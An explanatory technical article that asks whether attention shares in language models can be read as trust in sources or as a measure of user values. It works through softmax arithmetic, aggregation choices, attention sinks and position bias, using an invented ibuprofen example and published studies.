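# Attention weights as a proxy for trust: does a model's normalised attention reflect what its users value?

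## The claim and the background: attention, sources, reliance and trust

Current large language models depend on attention, a mechanism by which a neural network combines the pieces of its input according to numerical weights. For each position in a text, the model calculates how much weight to give each piece of text it can draw on in the next step of the computation, and these weights add up to one. The text often comes from several places. A search assistant receives retrieved documents, a software agent receives messages from other agents, and a recommender system receives the items a person has bought. Each distinguishable part of the input is a source. Anyone with access to the model's internals can add up the weights that fall on each source and rescale the totals to sum to one. The result looks like a division of trust, with 60 per cent for one document and 30 for another. Some researchers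 and developers interpret it that way, and some go further and treat the figures as a measure of what the model's users value.

In an invented example, an assistant built on a language model receives the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" together with three sources. Source A is a health agency's page that tells readers to check with a doctor or pharmacist first. Source B is a forum thread in which patients report taking both for years without trouble. Source C is an advertisement for a brand of ibuprofen. The assistant answers that the person should check with a doctor, and its attention shares are 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. These shares alone don't establish that the assistant trusts the agency twice as much as the forum, or that its users would want it to.

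That conclusion needs three inferences. The first, from attention to reliance, is that A did most to produce the answer because it has the largest share of attention. This is false if the assistant would have given the same answer with A deleted, for instance because it had learned the same advice in training. The second, from reliance to trust, is that A shaped the answer because a health agency is a credible source. This is false if A influenced the answer because it came first or repeated the words of the question, and the same page would have worked just as well under a pill seller's name. The third, from the model's trust to the users' values, fails if the person asking cares most about hearing from others with the same condition, which only B offers. Any of the three can fail while the other two hold, so evidence for one does not support the others.

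### How a model computes attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) traces attention to machine translation. Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one vector before producing any output, which lost information from long sentences. With attention, the network takes a weighted sum of the vectors for all the input words and computes new weights for each word it produces.

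The same survey explains the idea through a statistical estimator that Nadaraya and Watson proposed in 1964. To predict an unknown quantity y for a new case x, the estimator averages the known values y₁, y₂ and so on, and gives more weight to the cases that resemble x:

ŷ = Σᵢ α(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

Here a weight directly measures influence, since the prediction rises by exactly α(x, xᵢ) when yᵢ rises by one unit. Much of the appeal of attention weights as explanations probably comes from this interpretation, which is correct for a single weighted average. But a language model chains a very large number of such averages, with other operations in between.

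In the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, each token has three vectors, which the model obtains by multiplying the token's representation by matrices learned in training. The query belongs to the token that the model is currently processing. The key belongs to a token it may draw on, and the model compares the two by taking their dot product (multiply the components pair by pair, then add). The value vector is the content that a token passes on; the name has nothing to do with human values. Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and value vectors as the rows of three matrices, the calculation is

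Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the number of components in a key. Dividing by √d stops the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors. The number that results for one query and one key is the attention score. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results, so that token i receives exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

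A three-token example is small enough to work out by hand. Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let the query be (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score (divided by 2) | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and each weight is an exponential divided by that sum. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (3, 1), or about (0.94, 0.58). The model passes on only this vector, not the weights.

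Token 3 has a dot product of zero with the query and still receives 9 per cent. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so the advertisement in the medical example gets some weight whatever it contains. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, describe one alternative, sparsemax, which cuts low scores to zero, but they call softmax the most common choice. Each weight also depends on the other tokens. Adding a fourth token with the same key as token 1 lowers token 1's weight from 0.665 to 0.40, although neither its key nor the query has changed. A low weight may therefore reflect other tokens' high scores more than anything about the token that received it.

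Softmax makes the weights sum to one over every token the model can attend to: the question, the developer's instructions, the punctuation and the answer so far, along with the text of A, B and C. Rescaling over sources is a second normalisation. If only tokens 2 and 3 in the table belonged to the sources under comparison, rescaling would turn 0.245 and 0.090 into 0.73 and 0.27, and the result would no longer show the two thirds of the weight that fell on token 1.

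Each calculation of this kind is called a head. A transformer runs many heads side by side in each layer, and each layer after the first works on vectors that the layers below have already mixed. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each of its 1,024 heads has its own set of attention weights for every token that the model processes. The attention on source A therefore has no single value until somebody decides which heads, layers and positions to combine, and how.

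### Reliance, credibility, trust and user value

A model's reliance on a source is how much its output changes when someone removes or alters the source. One convenient measure is the change in the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If "check with a doctor" has a probability of 0.90 with all three sources present and 0.50 without A, the reliance on A for that answer is 0.40. If the probability stays at 0.90, the reliance is zero, however much attention A received. Measuring reliance requires an intervention, whereas anyone can read attention weights after a single run, which is a large part of why people want to use the weights instead.

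Credibility is how likely a source is to be right. It has to be judged independently of the model, for example from the agency's record or by a panel of pharmacists. Using the model's own weights to decide which sources are credible would make the argument circular, because every model would then appear to trust credible sources.

Here, a model trusts a source when it gives the source weight because of the source's credibility. The weight must respond to signs of credibility, but the model need not hold an attitude or a belief. We can test for that response by keeping the text of page A word for word and replacing the agency's name with that of a pill seller. If the model then relies on the page less, it is responding to who published it. If its reliance doesn't change, the page influenced the answer for some other reason, and "trust" is the wrong word even though the answer was sound.

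User value means what users say, on reflection, matters to them. Clicks and purchases are evidence of this, but sometimes poor evidence. For example, a person who asks about blood-pressure tablets may click on an advertisement and say afterwards that it did not belong in a medical answer.

All this concerns a model's trust in its sources. A person's trust in the AI system is a separate subject, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the literature on it in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. A common definition in that literature treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on an AI system, much as they rely on a chair, because real trust presupposes that the trusted party has good will or responds to normative commitments.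 Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not that argument is right.

Their review also distinguishes trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour, and cites cases where they do not match. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. So even in people, who can report their attitudes, a change in behaviour does not reliably indicate trust. Inferring trust from reliance in a language model has the same weakness, and there is no self-report as credible as a person's to check it against. The user's trust can also differ from the model's reliance, as when a person trusts the assistant completely while the assistant relies on the advertisement.

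### Who draws these inferences

The inference from attention to reliance starts with standard accounts of attention. Galassi and colleagues describe its core idea as computing a distribution of weights over the input, with higher values for more relevant elements. Chaudhari and colleagues present as a hypothesis that the size of a weight correlates with how relevant a region of the input is to the prediction. Both surveys report experiments from 2019 that dispute this, and Galassi and colleagues add that attention is not a reliable means of explanation. Relevance is also distinct from reliance and trust. An advertisement for ibuprofen is highly relevant to a question about ibuprofen, even if the answer doesn't depend on it and it doesn't deserve belief.

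Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, built a working tool on the assumption. They interpreted the weight between an input word and an output word as the input word's influence on the output word, and reasoned that a good translation should show strong, focused links. Their confidence score has three parts. The first adds up the weight each input token received during translation and penalises totals far from 1.0 by −log(1 + (1 − total)²), averaged over the input. A total of 1.0 incurs no penalty; with natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.49 for a total of 0.2 and about 1.18 for a total of 2.5. The other two parts penalise scattered weights, one for the output tokens and one for the input tokens, using entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the weight is on one token.

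The score appears to separate good translations from bad ones in extreme cases, but over a larger sample it has almost no relation to human judgement. A translation that turned a sentence about traffic accidents in Latvia into one about the EU's year of intercultural dialogue scored −5.85, while a good translation of a simple sentence scored −2.02. For the larger sample, native Latvian speakers compared the output of two translation systems on 200 sentences in each direction. Rikters and Fishel then calculated Kendall's τ, here the number of pairs on which the score and the speakers agreed, minus the number on which they disagreed, divided by the total. It was 0.086 from English to Latvian and −0.153 from Latvian to English, which means the score matched the human judgement in about 54 per cent and 42 per cent of pairs respectively, no better than chance. Rikters and Fishel call the correlation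 weak in their abstract but good in their conclusion.

The score did have some practical use. Rikters and Fishel machine-translated millions of news sentences to make extra training data, kept the half with the highest scores, and trained new systems on it. From Latvian to English, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 2.22 points on 200 development sentences compared with training on all the extra data. On the full test set, the gain was about one point, and from English to Latvian the filtering lowered BLEU from 13.50 to 12.76. When they used the score to choose between two systems' translations, it helped where the systems were about equally good and hurt where one was clearly better. Their explanation was that the score measures confidence, so a poorly trained system's bad output may score higher than a better system's decent output. "Being confident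 does not mean being right", they wrote. Likewise, a model choosing among sources can concentrate its weights on the forum thread and be wrong.

Researchers also disagree on whether high entropy in the attention weights indicates high or low confidence. Galassi and colleagues also speculate that the spread of the weights could indicate a system's confidence, but they associate high entropy with success, whereas Rikters and Fishel penalise it. Galassi and colleagues may have made a slip, since a few lines earlier they treat near-uniform weights, which have the highest entropy, as a sign of failure.

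The clearest recent case of inferring trust from attention is the work of He and colleagues on systems in which several language models exchange messages. To compute their "Attention Trust Score", they feed the attention weights on an incoming message to simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect faults such as factual errors or bias. In the example they display, the untrustworthy messages drew more attention than the sound one, so reading large weights as trust would have ranked them in the wrong order. The method relies on the labels and the pattern across attention heads, so even where it succeeds, it doesn't support reading a larger share of attention as more trust.

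Some papers on recommender systems treat attention weights as evidence of what users value. In *Recommendation with Attribute-aware Product Networks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a larger attention weight on an attribute to mean that the user may prefer that attribute more. For two people who had watched *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas*, their model gave one a weight of 0.60 for the actor and the other a weight of 0.52 for the director. They conclude that the first is keen on Johnny Depp and the second likes Terry Gilliam. *IntentRec* (2024) uses the highest attention weight to define a user's "primary intent". Yet Liu and colleagues concede in their introduction that buying two items together need not reveal a person's genuine preferences, and their model learned its weights from records of that kind.

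## From token weights to a share for each source

The medical example used shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 without showing how to calculate them. To calculate such shares from a model's many sets of attention weights, an analyst must decide which tokens' attention to count, which layers and heads to include, how to combine the weights within a source, and what to divide by. Researchers have made each of these decisions in several ways, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the same sources.

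### Choosing tokens, layers and heads

Every attention weight runs from a token the model is processing (the reading token) to a token it draws on. The reading tokens may come from the user's question or from the answer. Using question tokens takes less computation, because their weights are available before the model has written anything. But in most current language models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *HeadRank* (2026), a method for sorting search results, therefore uses prompts that place the documents before the question. In an assistant that puts the question first, the question's tokens give sources A, B and C no weight. Answer tokens always come after the sources, and their weights are more closely related to how the answer came about, which is what a share is supposed to describe.

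The simplest way to handle layers and heads is to average over them. If w_h(t, i) is the weight from reading token t to input token i in head h, H is the set of heads chosen from all layers, and T is the set of reading tokens, the average weight on token i is

a(i) = (1 / |H||T|) Σ_{h∈H} Σ_{t∈T} w_h(t, i)

where |H| and |T| are the numbers of heads and reading tokens. The formula is harmless in itself, but a great deal depends on what goes into H.

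In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) examined three small models layer by layer on questions that require several steps. One example asks for the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, which requires finding the year first. In Llama 3.2 3B, only certain layers ranked the right paragraphs near the top, and most of these were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph for the step that doesn't depend on another (here, finding the year), and later layers the paragraphs for the steps that do. A source that supplies the year could have a large share in one layer and a small one in another, and an average over all layers would hide the difference.

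The choice of heads matters too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, define a query-focused retrieval score, or QRscore, for each head. The "query" q is the user's question here, not the query vector inside the attention mechanism, and d is a document:

QRscore_h(q, d) = (1/|q|) Σ_{t∈q} Σ_{i∈d} w_h(t, i)

The score is the sum of the weights on all the document's tokens, averaged over the question's tokens. Zhang and colleagues first calculated it on examples where they knew which documents were relevant, and kept the heads that put the most weight on those documents. They kept 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama 3.1 70B. They then ranked new documents by averaging the score over only these heads.

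Zhang and colleagues compared their selected heads with the method of *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024), which uses every head in every layer. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, the ten passages that ranked highest with Llama 3.1 70B contained 88.3 per cent of the relevant ones with selected heads and 58.2 per cent with all heads. Part of that gap may be due to selecting the heads on 70 examples from the same benchmark. When they used the heads selected on LongMemEval for CLIPPER, a set of claims about books, the figures for the top five passages were 98.2 per cent with selected heads and 94.2 per cent with all heads. The advantage is smaller there, but both methods used the same model and passages.

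There is no settled criterion for choosing which heads to use. An earlier method identifies copying heads by counting how often a head gives its largest weight to the same token that the model is writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the top 32 heads by that criterion with the top 32 by their own and found only eight in common.

### Combining the tokens of a source

Suppose these decisions give the following average weights for the medical answer. The numbers are again invented, and they differ from the earlier shares to keep the arithmetic simple. The first token of the input receives 0.62, which is typical of an attention sink, a token that draws attention whatever its content. The instructions and the question receive 0.18, and the earlier tokens of the answer receive 0.10. The sources receive the remaining 0.10: 0.050 for the health agency's page (A, 400 tokens), 0.030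 for the forum thread (B, 100 tokens) and 0.020 for the advertisement (C, 50 tokens).

These source figures are attention masses, the sums of the weights on all of a source's tokens:

m(s) = Σ_{i∈s} a(i)

An analyst can also divide the mass by the number of tokens, m(s)/|s|, or take only the largest weight on any one token, max_{i∈s} a(i). Fu and colleagues use a version of the maximum, and they also take the maximum over the reading tokens instead of the average. For the table, let the largest single weight be 0.004 in A, 0.009 in B and 0.006 in C.

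| How the tokens are combined | A (agency) | B (forum) | C (advertisement) | Shares A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (mass) | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| Average per token | 0.000125 | 0.000300 | 0.000400 | 15% / 36% / 48% |
| Largest single weight | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 21% / 47% / 32% |

The agency ranks first by total weight, the advertisement by average weight per token and the forum by largest single weight, although the model, the answer and the token weights are the same in every row. Averaging reverses the order that summing gives. Anyone who read the shares as trust would have to conclude that the assistant trusts the advertisement least when the weights are summed and most when that sum is divided by length.

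Length explains the reversal. The sources have 550 tokens in total, so if every source token received the same weight, A would get 73 per cent of the mass, B 18 and C 9. A's actual share of 50 per cent is well below that, while C's 20 per cent is more than double. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* argues that its aggregation avoids favouring long documents because each question token's weights sum to one. That limits the total weight the documents receive together, but doesn't affect how it is divided among them.

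Averaging per token has a different weakness, because the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between sources. Say the agency's page contains a 40-token warning box that accounts for 0.030 of the page's total weight of 0.050. The page as a whole has the lowest average of any source, but if the box is counted as a separate source, its average is 0.00075, the highest of all, and the average for the rest of the page drops to about 0.00006. The weights of the two parts still add up to 0.050. Partly for this reason, *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method that also handles audio and video, sums the weights. Averages also dilute a long source in which only a few tokens matter, so *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages only the tokens with the largest weights.

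Mass seems the better default for dividing attention among sources, because it adds up and doesn't change when a page is split in two. However, it needs to be read alongside the length baseline. A's 50 per cent, for example, is less than the 73 per cent it would have received if attention were spread evenly.

Few studies compare aggregation methods directly. Yan and colleagues did so for video, using questions for which people had marked the seconds that contain the evidence. Ranking the seconds by attention mass gave an AUROC of 0.60, meaning that a marked second had a 60% chance of ranking above an unmarked one. Counting one vote from each answer token, for the position with its largest weight, gave between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) treat the aggregation method, the document's quality, its position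 and the type of token as factors that affect what attention weights indicate about a retrieved document. They used this analysis to rank, place and filter documents without further training, and report that models made better use of the documents than with the baseline methods.

Success at ranking is limited evidence for attention shares, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. Squaring the three masses in the example keeps their order, so every ranking test gives the same result, but the shares change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to about 66, 24 and 11. Even if an aggregation ranked documents perfectly, we could not tell from the ranking whether the agency's page deserves half or two thirds.

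### Dividing by the total

The last step is short. The attention share of a source s is its mass divided by the masses of all the sources under comparison:

share(s) = m(s) / Σ_r m(r)

The main benefit of shares is that they make ratios easy to see. Other tokens hold nine tenths of the weight, so 0.050 and 0.030 both look negligible, and the per-token figures have three zeros after the decimal point. Shares of 50 and 30 per cent show at once that A received five thirds as much weight as B. Shares also put different answers and models on one scale. If a second model gave the same sources 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, its shares would match the first model's, although each mass would be four times as large. Yan and colleagues give a related reason for judging sources relative to one another: the absolute scale of attention changes with input length and the model.

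A common scale does not define what counts as a large share. Yan and colleagues mark a source as evidence if its mass is at least 1.5 times the average of the other sources of the same kind. A passes, since 0.050 is twice the average of 0.030 and 0.020. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also uses a factor of 1.5, but applies it to rescaled estimates of each document's influence that do not come from attention weights. A document must exceed 1.5 times an even share, which is 0.50 for three documents. Applied to the attention shares, that rule would narrowly exclude A.

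Rescaling also requires that no score is negative, but common corrections can produce negative scores. Zhang and colleagues compute each document's score a second time with "N/A" in place of the question, and subtract it to remove attention that the document would attract regardless of the question. Suppose the "N/A" scores were 0.045 for A, 0.010 for B and 0.022 for C. The corrected scores would be 0.005, 0.020 and −0.002, and dividing by their total would give A 22 per cent, B 87 per cent and C minus 9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues only rank documents, so negative scores are not a problem for them. Computing shares requires an extra rule, such as counting only positive scores, which would give A 20 per cent and B 80 per cent.

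The division discards the total attention that the sources received. If the three masses had been 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, the shares would still be 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but the sources would have received one hundredth of the attention instead of one tenth. That total can be informative. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, *AttnComp* (2025) found that the first token received more attention as the retrieved documents became less relevant. This signal disappears when the calculation includes only the sources, because their shares must sum to one even if every source is useless. *ReFilter* (2026) describes a system that learns its own weights for retrieved text. These weights need not sum to one, so the system can lower them all together.

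A source's share also depends on which other sources are present. If source D, a leaflet about parking at the pharmacy, is added and takes 0.025 of the weight from the first token, the masses of A, B and C don't change, but their shares fall to 40, 24 and 16 per cent, and D gets 20. Neither the agency's page nor the model's use of it has changed, so a fall in A's share from one answer to the next is not evidence of lost trust unless the sources were the same.

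D can change the ratio of A to B when weights are averaged over heads. Within a single head, the ratio stays the same as long as the scores of A's and B's tokens do, because softmax divides their exponentials by the same sum. Suppose A gets 0.08 and B gets 0.02 in one head, while A gets 0.02 and B gets 0.04 in another, so that the averages are 0.05 and 0.03. If D then takes 80 per cent of all the weight in the first head and almost none in the second, the first head's figures shrink to 0.016 and 0.004, which is still four to one. But the averages become 0.018 for A, the agency, and 0.022 for B, the forum, so a leaflet about parking (D) has reversed their order.

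### Averaging shares or summing masses

An answer has many tokens, and the analyst can combine their weights before or after converting them to shares. Suppose one answer token has a weight of 0.50 on A and almost no weight on B, while another has 0.02 on B and almost no weight on A. If we calculate shares for each token and then average them, A gets about 100 per cent for the first token and 0 for the second, so the result is 50/50. If we add the weights first, A has 0.50 out of 0.52, so the result is about 96/4.

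Summing masses first is the same as averaging the shares with each token weighted by the total attention it gives to the sources. Averaging the shares directly counts every token equally, including a comma whose weights on the sources are close to zero and mostly noise. Summed masses are therefore safer for an overall figure. An analyst who wants to know whether any part of the answer drew on B should look at the tokens separately, because the one that did barely shows in the 96/4 split.

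The same choice arises when combining heads and layers. *ATTNSR* (2026) normalises within each layer and then combines the layers with a geometric mean, which favours sources that receive steady attention across layers. If two layers give source A weights of 0.60 and 0.01, source B 0.30 and 0.30, and source C 0.10 and 0.69, an ordinary average puts B last with 30 per cent. The geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, puts B first with 47 per cent and A last with 12 per cent.

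### Covered mass, entropy and agreement between layers

AttnSR trains software agents by reinforcement learning. An agent may take dozens of steps and receive feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end. AttnSR uses attention to divide an additional reward among the earlier steps. The sources here are the agent's own past messages and the observations it received in return.

For each of six layers, the method sums the weights on every earlier message and averages over heads and reading tokens. It doesn't rescale these masses over the earlier steps, so attention that goes elsewhere still counts. It then works backwards from the final step, whose relevance r is set to 1:

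r_k = 0.85 Σ_{j>k} r_j G(j, k)

G(j, k) is the average of the masses that step j puts on the agent's message and on the observation from step k. An early step can gain relevance indirectly, through later steps that attend to it. If the final step puts 0.10 on step 2 and 0.02 on step 1, and step 2 puts 0.30 on step 1, then step 2 has a relevance of 0.085. Step 1 has a relevance of 0.039, more than double the 0.017 it would get from the direct link alone.

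Before distributing any reward, the method calculates a confidence figure from three quantities that an analyst could report alongside ordinary attention shares.

Covered mass is the total attention on the items under comparison, the number that rescaling drops. AttnSR divides it by 0.20 and caps the result at 1. In the medical example the covered mass is 0.10, so this component is 0.50.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the shares p are spread over n items: H = −Σ p log p / log n. It is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one item has everything. AttnSR converts it into a measure of focus, (1 − H)/0.15, again capped at 1. Independent work gives some reason to record concentration. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's weights depart from an even spread, and a simple classifier trained on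 these measurements predicted well whether answers were correct. But its features describe individual heads, and the most useful ones were concentrated in the middle layers, so this result alone doesn't show that an even split among three sources is a warning sign.

Agreement between layers measures how close each layer's shares are to the combined shares. A layer's distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which lies between 0 and 1, and agreement is 1 minus the average distance. AttnSR calculates the final confidence by multiplying mass by focus within each layer, averaging the products over the layers, and multiplying that average by the agreement.

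Suppose the medical figures come from two layers, each with a covered mass of 0.10:

| Layer | Shares A / B / C | Normalised entropy | Mass component | Focus component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Upper | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The products average about 0.26. The combined shares are roughly 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, each layer's shares differ from them by about 0.20, and the agreement is 0.80. Confidence is 0.21. If all the masses were ten times smaller, the shares, entropy and agreement would not change, but confidence would fall to 0.02. A's comfortable lead comes from one layer, while the other gives the forum the largest share.

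AttnSR's own shares are less informative than these because the method standardises the logarithms of the steps' relevances to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before applying softmax. With only two earlier steps, the standardised values are always 1 and −1, whether the relevances were 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. After a small correction against recent steps, the more relevant step gets 92 per cent if it is the earlier one and 82 per cent if it is the later. The focus component is then at its maximum in every case, so it doesn't show when the two steps were nearly tied. With more steps the effect is less extreme, but the standardisation still removes the overall size of the gaps.

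In training, the approach worked well on one of three benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, AttnSR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on 274 test tasks from 91.2 per cent with ordinary training to 97.1 per cent. A control that ignored attention and gave later steps more reward reached 92.3 per cent. Gains on ScienceWorld (28.6 to 30.9 per cent) and WebShop (40.2 to 41.0) were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The control also dropped the confidence figure and changed the size of the rewards, so the comparison can't show how much attention contributed or whether the three safeguards helped. The paper calls attention a heuristic signal of relevance, not evidence that a step caused the outcome, and doesn't present the confidence figure as a probability that the attribution is correct.

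Attention also doesn't determine whether a step earns a reward or a penalty. AttnSR takes the sign from the outcome, positive if the agent did better than its running average and negative if it did worse, because a step with a large weight may have helped or hurt. A forum post that misled the medical assistant could have the same share, covered mass and agreement between layers as one that corrected it.

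## Attention drawn by position rather than content

In the worked medical example, the first token of the input received 62 per cent of the attention, about six times as much as the three sources together. This figure is invented but not extreme. In a model examined in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average, and 83 per cent in layer 21. Rescaling over sources removes that token from the calculation, but does not correct for the effect of position on how the remaining attention is divided among the sources.

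### Why attention sinks form

Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in language models in 2023. They attributed the sinks to softmax, an explanation that the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls widely discussed. Softmax weights must sum to one and depend only on the differences between scores, so scoring every token −5 produces the same weights as scoring every token 5. Low scores therefore can't signal to the rest of the model that no token is relevant. The head must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

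A sink can work as an off switch because its value vector is usually close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If a₀ is the weight on the sink and v(i) is the value vector of token i, then

output ≈ (1 − a₀) Σ_{i≥1} [a(i) / (1 − a₀)] v(i)

The sum is a weighted average over the other tokens, and the factor in front scales it down. When the sink receives 0.95 of the attention, the factor is 0.05, so the head contributes very little, whichever source receives the most attention among the remaining tokens.

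Later papers differ on how fundamental the cause of sinks is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also interprets sinks as a substitute for a gate, a control that strengthens or weakens a head's output depending on the input. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training with softmax tends to concentrate weight on a few tokens, so sinks can emerge as a by-product. These accounts are compatible, since one concerns what a sink does and the other how training produces it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some computations require a sink. If so, better training alone won't remove sinks from models that use ordinary softmax.

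A token can become a sink without being first. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token with an end-of-sequence marker at different places in otherwise identical text. The marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 per cent of evaluations of ordinary models. Without the marker, a sink formed at the first position. If an analyst joins retrieved documents with special markers, a sink may therefore form inside what the analyst counts as a source.

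### Designs that reduce the sink

If an attention sink is a makeshift gate, adding a real gate should make it unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tested this by multiplying each head's output by a factor computed from the token being processed. Average attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in layer 21 it fell from 83 to 4 per cent. Each head needs its own gate value. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), sharing one value across heads still left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token. The gate also has to respond to the current input. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks in place.

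Another design adds a learned term to the softmax calculation. The term can absorb weight but doesn't belong to any token in the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the term took most of the sink's weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final MiniMax model leaves the term out, partly because of the added complexity.

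A smaller sink doesn't make attention shares more trustworthy. Suppose a head in an ordinary model puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink and 0.06 on source A, the health agency's page. A head in a gated model might put 0.60 on A, but if the gate then multiplies the head's output by 0.1, A's effective weight is also 0.06. Judged by attention weights alone, the gated model would seem to draw ten times as heavily on the page. An analyst needs the gate values as well as the weights to interpret a gated model, and can't directly compare its attention shares with those of an ungated one.

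### What the sink's weight can indicate

Sink mass can indicate how relevant the context is. *AttnComp* compared four kinds of context for the same questions: the top 20 search results, results 41 to 60, results 81 to 100, and 20 random documents. Attention on the first token rose as the documents became less relevant. That pattern fits the off-switch account, but the switch is imperfect, because some documents still received high attention even when all of them were irrelevant. The source with the largest attention share may therefore be as useless as the others.

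*AttnComp* fine-tunes one attention layer so that weight moves to the instruction at the start of the prompt when no retrieved document is relevant, which provides a usable warning. Its confidence score is one minus the weight on that instruction. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, answers with confidence below 0.1 averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.13, and those above 0.9 averaged 0.91. Across all answers, the correlation between confidence and F1 was a modest 0.35. The score measures the quality of the retrieved documents, so it can mislead when the model can answer correctly without them.

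In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used sink attention to look for false citations. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with a numbered citation after each sentence, and a larger model judged whether the cited document supported the sentence. They measured sink attention at each citation number as the attention each head gave to the first token. In both models, it was higher for correct citations than for false ones.

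The detector combines sink attention with three other internal measurements. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached an AUROC of 0.737, where guessing would give 0.5. Only a third of the citations it flagged were false, compared with 19 per cent of all citations. Removing sink attention and one other measurement together lowered the AUROC to 0.677, so it is unknown how much sink attention contributes on its own.

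A large sink accompanies poor documents in *AttnComp* and correct citations in *FACTUM*, so sink mass has no single interpretation. *AttnComp* measures the sink at the question's tokens, before any answer exists, while *FACTUM* measures it at the citation number, where Dassen and colleagues think it helps the model combine what it has already gathered. An analyst who wants to use sink mass as a signal has to measure it at fixed tokens and check on labelled examples whether a larger sink is a good or bad sign.

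### Position bias among the sources

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured how much attention the question's tokens gave to each document in a list. In all ten models they tested, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, documents at the beginning and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle. They call this U-shaped pattern the attention basin.

The U-shaped pattern depends on the model detecting separate documents. It disappeared when Yi and colleagues shuffled 20 documents and removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that models favour the documents at the start and end of a set, much as they favour the first and last tokens of a text. The test removed several cues at once, so it doesn't show which one matters.

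Content still affected attention more than position did. In nine of the models, documents that contained the evidence received an average attention of 0.0222 in random order, and irrelevant documents received 0.0058, a ratio of 3.8. Yi and colleagues then moved the documents that the search system ranked highest to the positions that tended to receive more attention in each model. The figures became 0.0236 and 0.0050, a ratio of 4.7. The documents had not changed, so order alone increased the apparent preference for good evidence by about a quarter.

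Reordering also raised average accuracy on HotpotQA from 42.6 to 44.7 per cent, while putting the best-ranked document last raised it to 43.6. On a second set of multi-step questions, reordering raised accuracy from 32.8 to 34.7 per cent and putting the best-ranked document last raised it to 34.5, so most of the benefit there was available without measuring attention.

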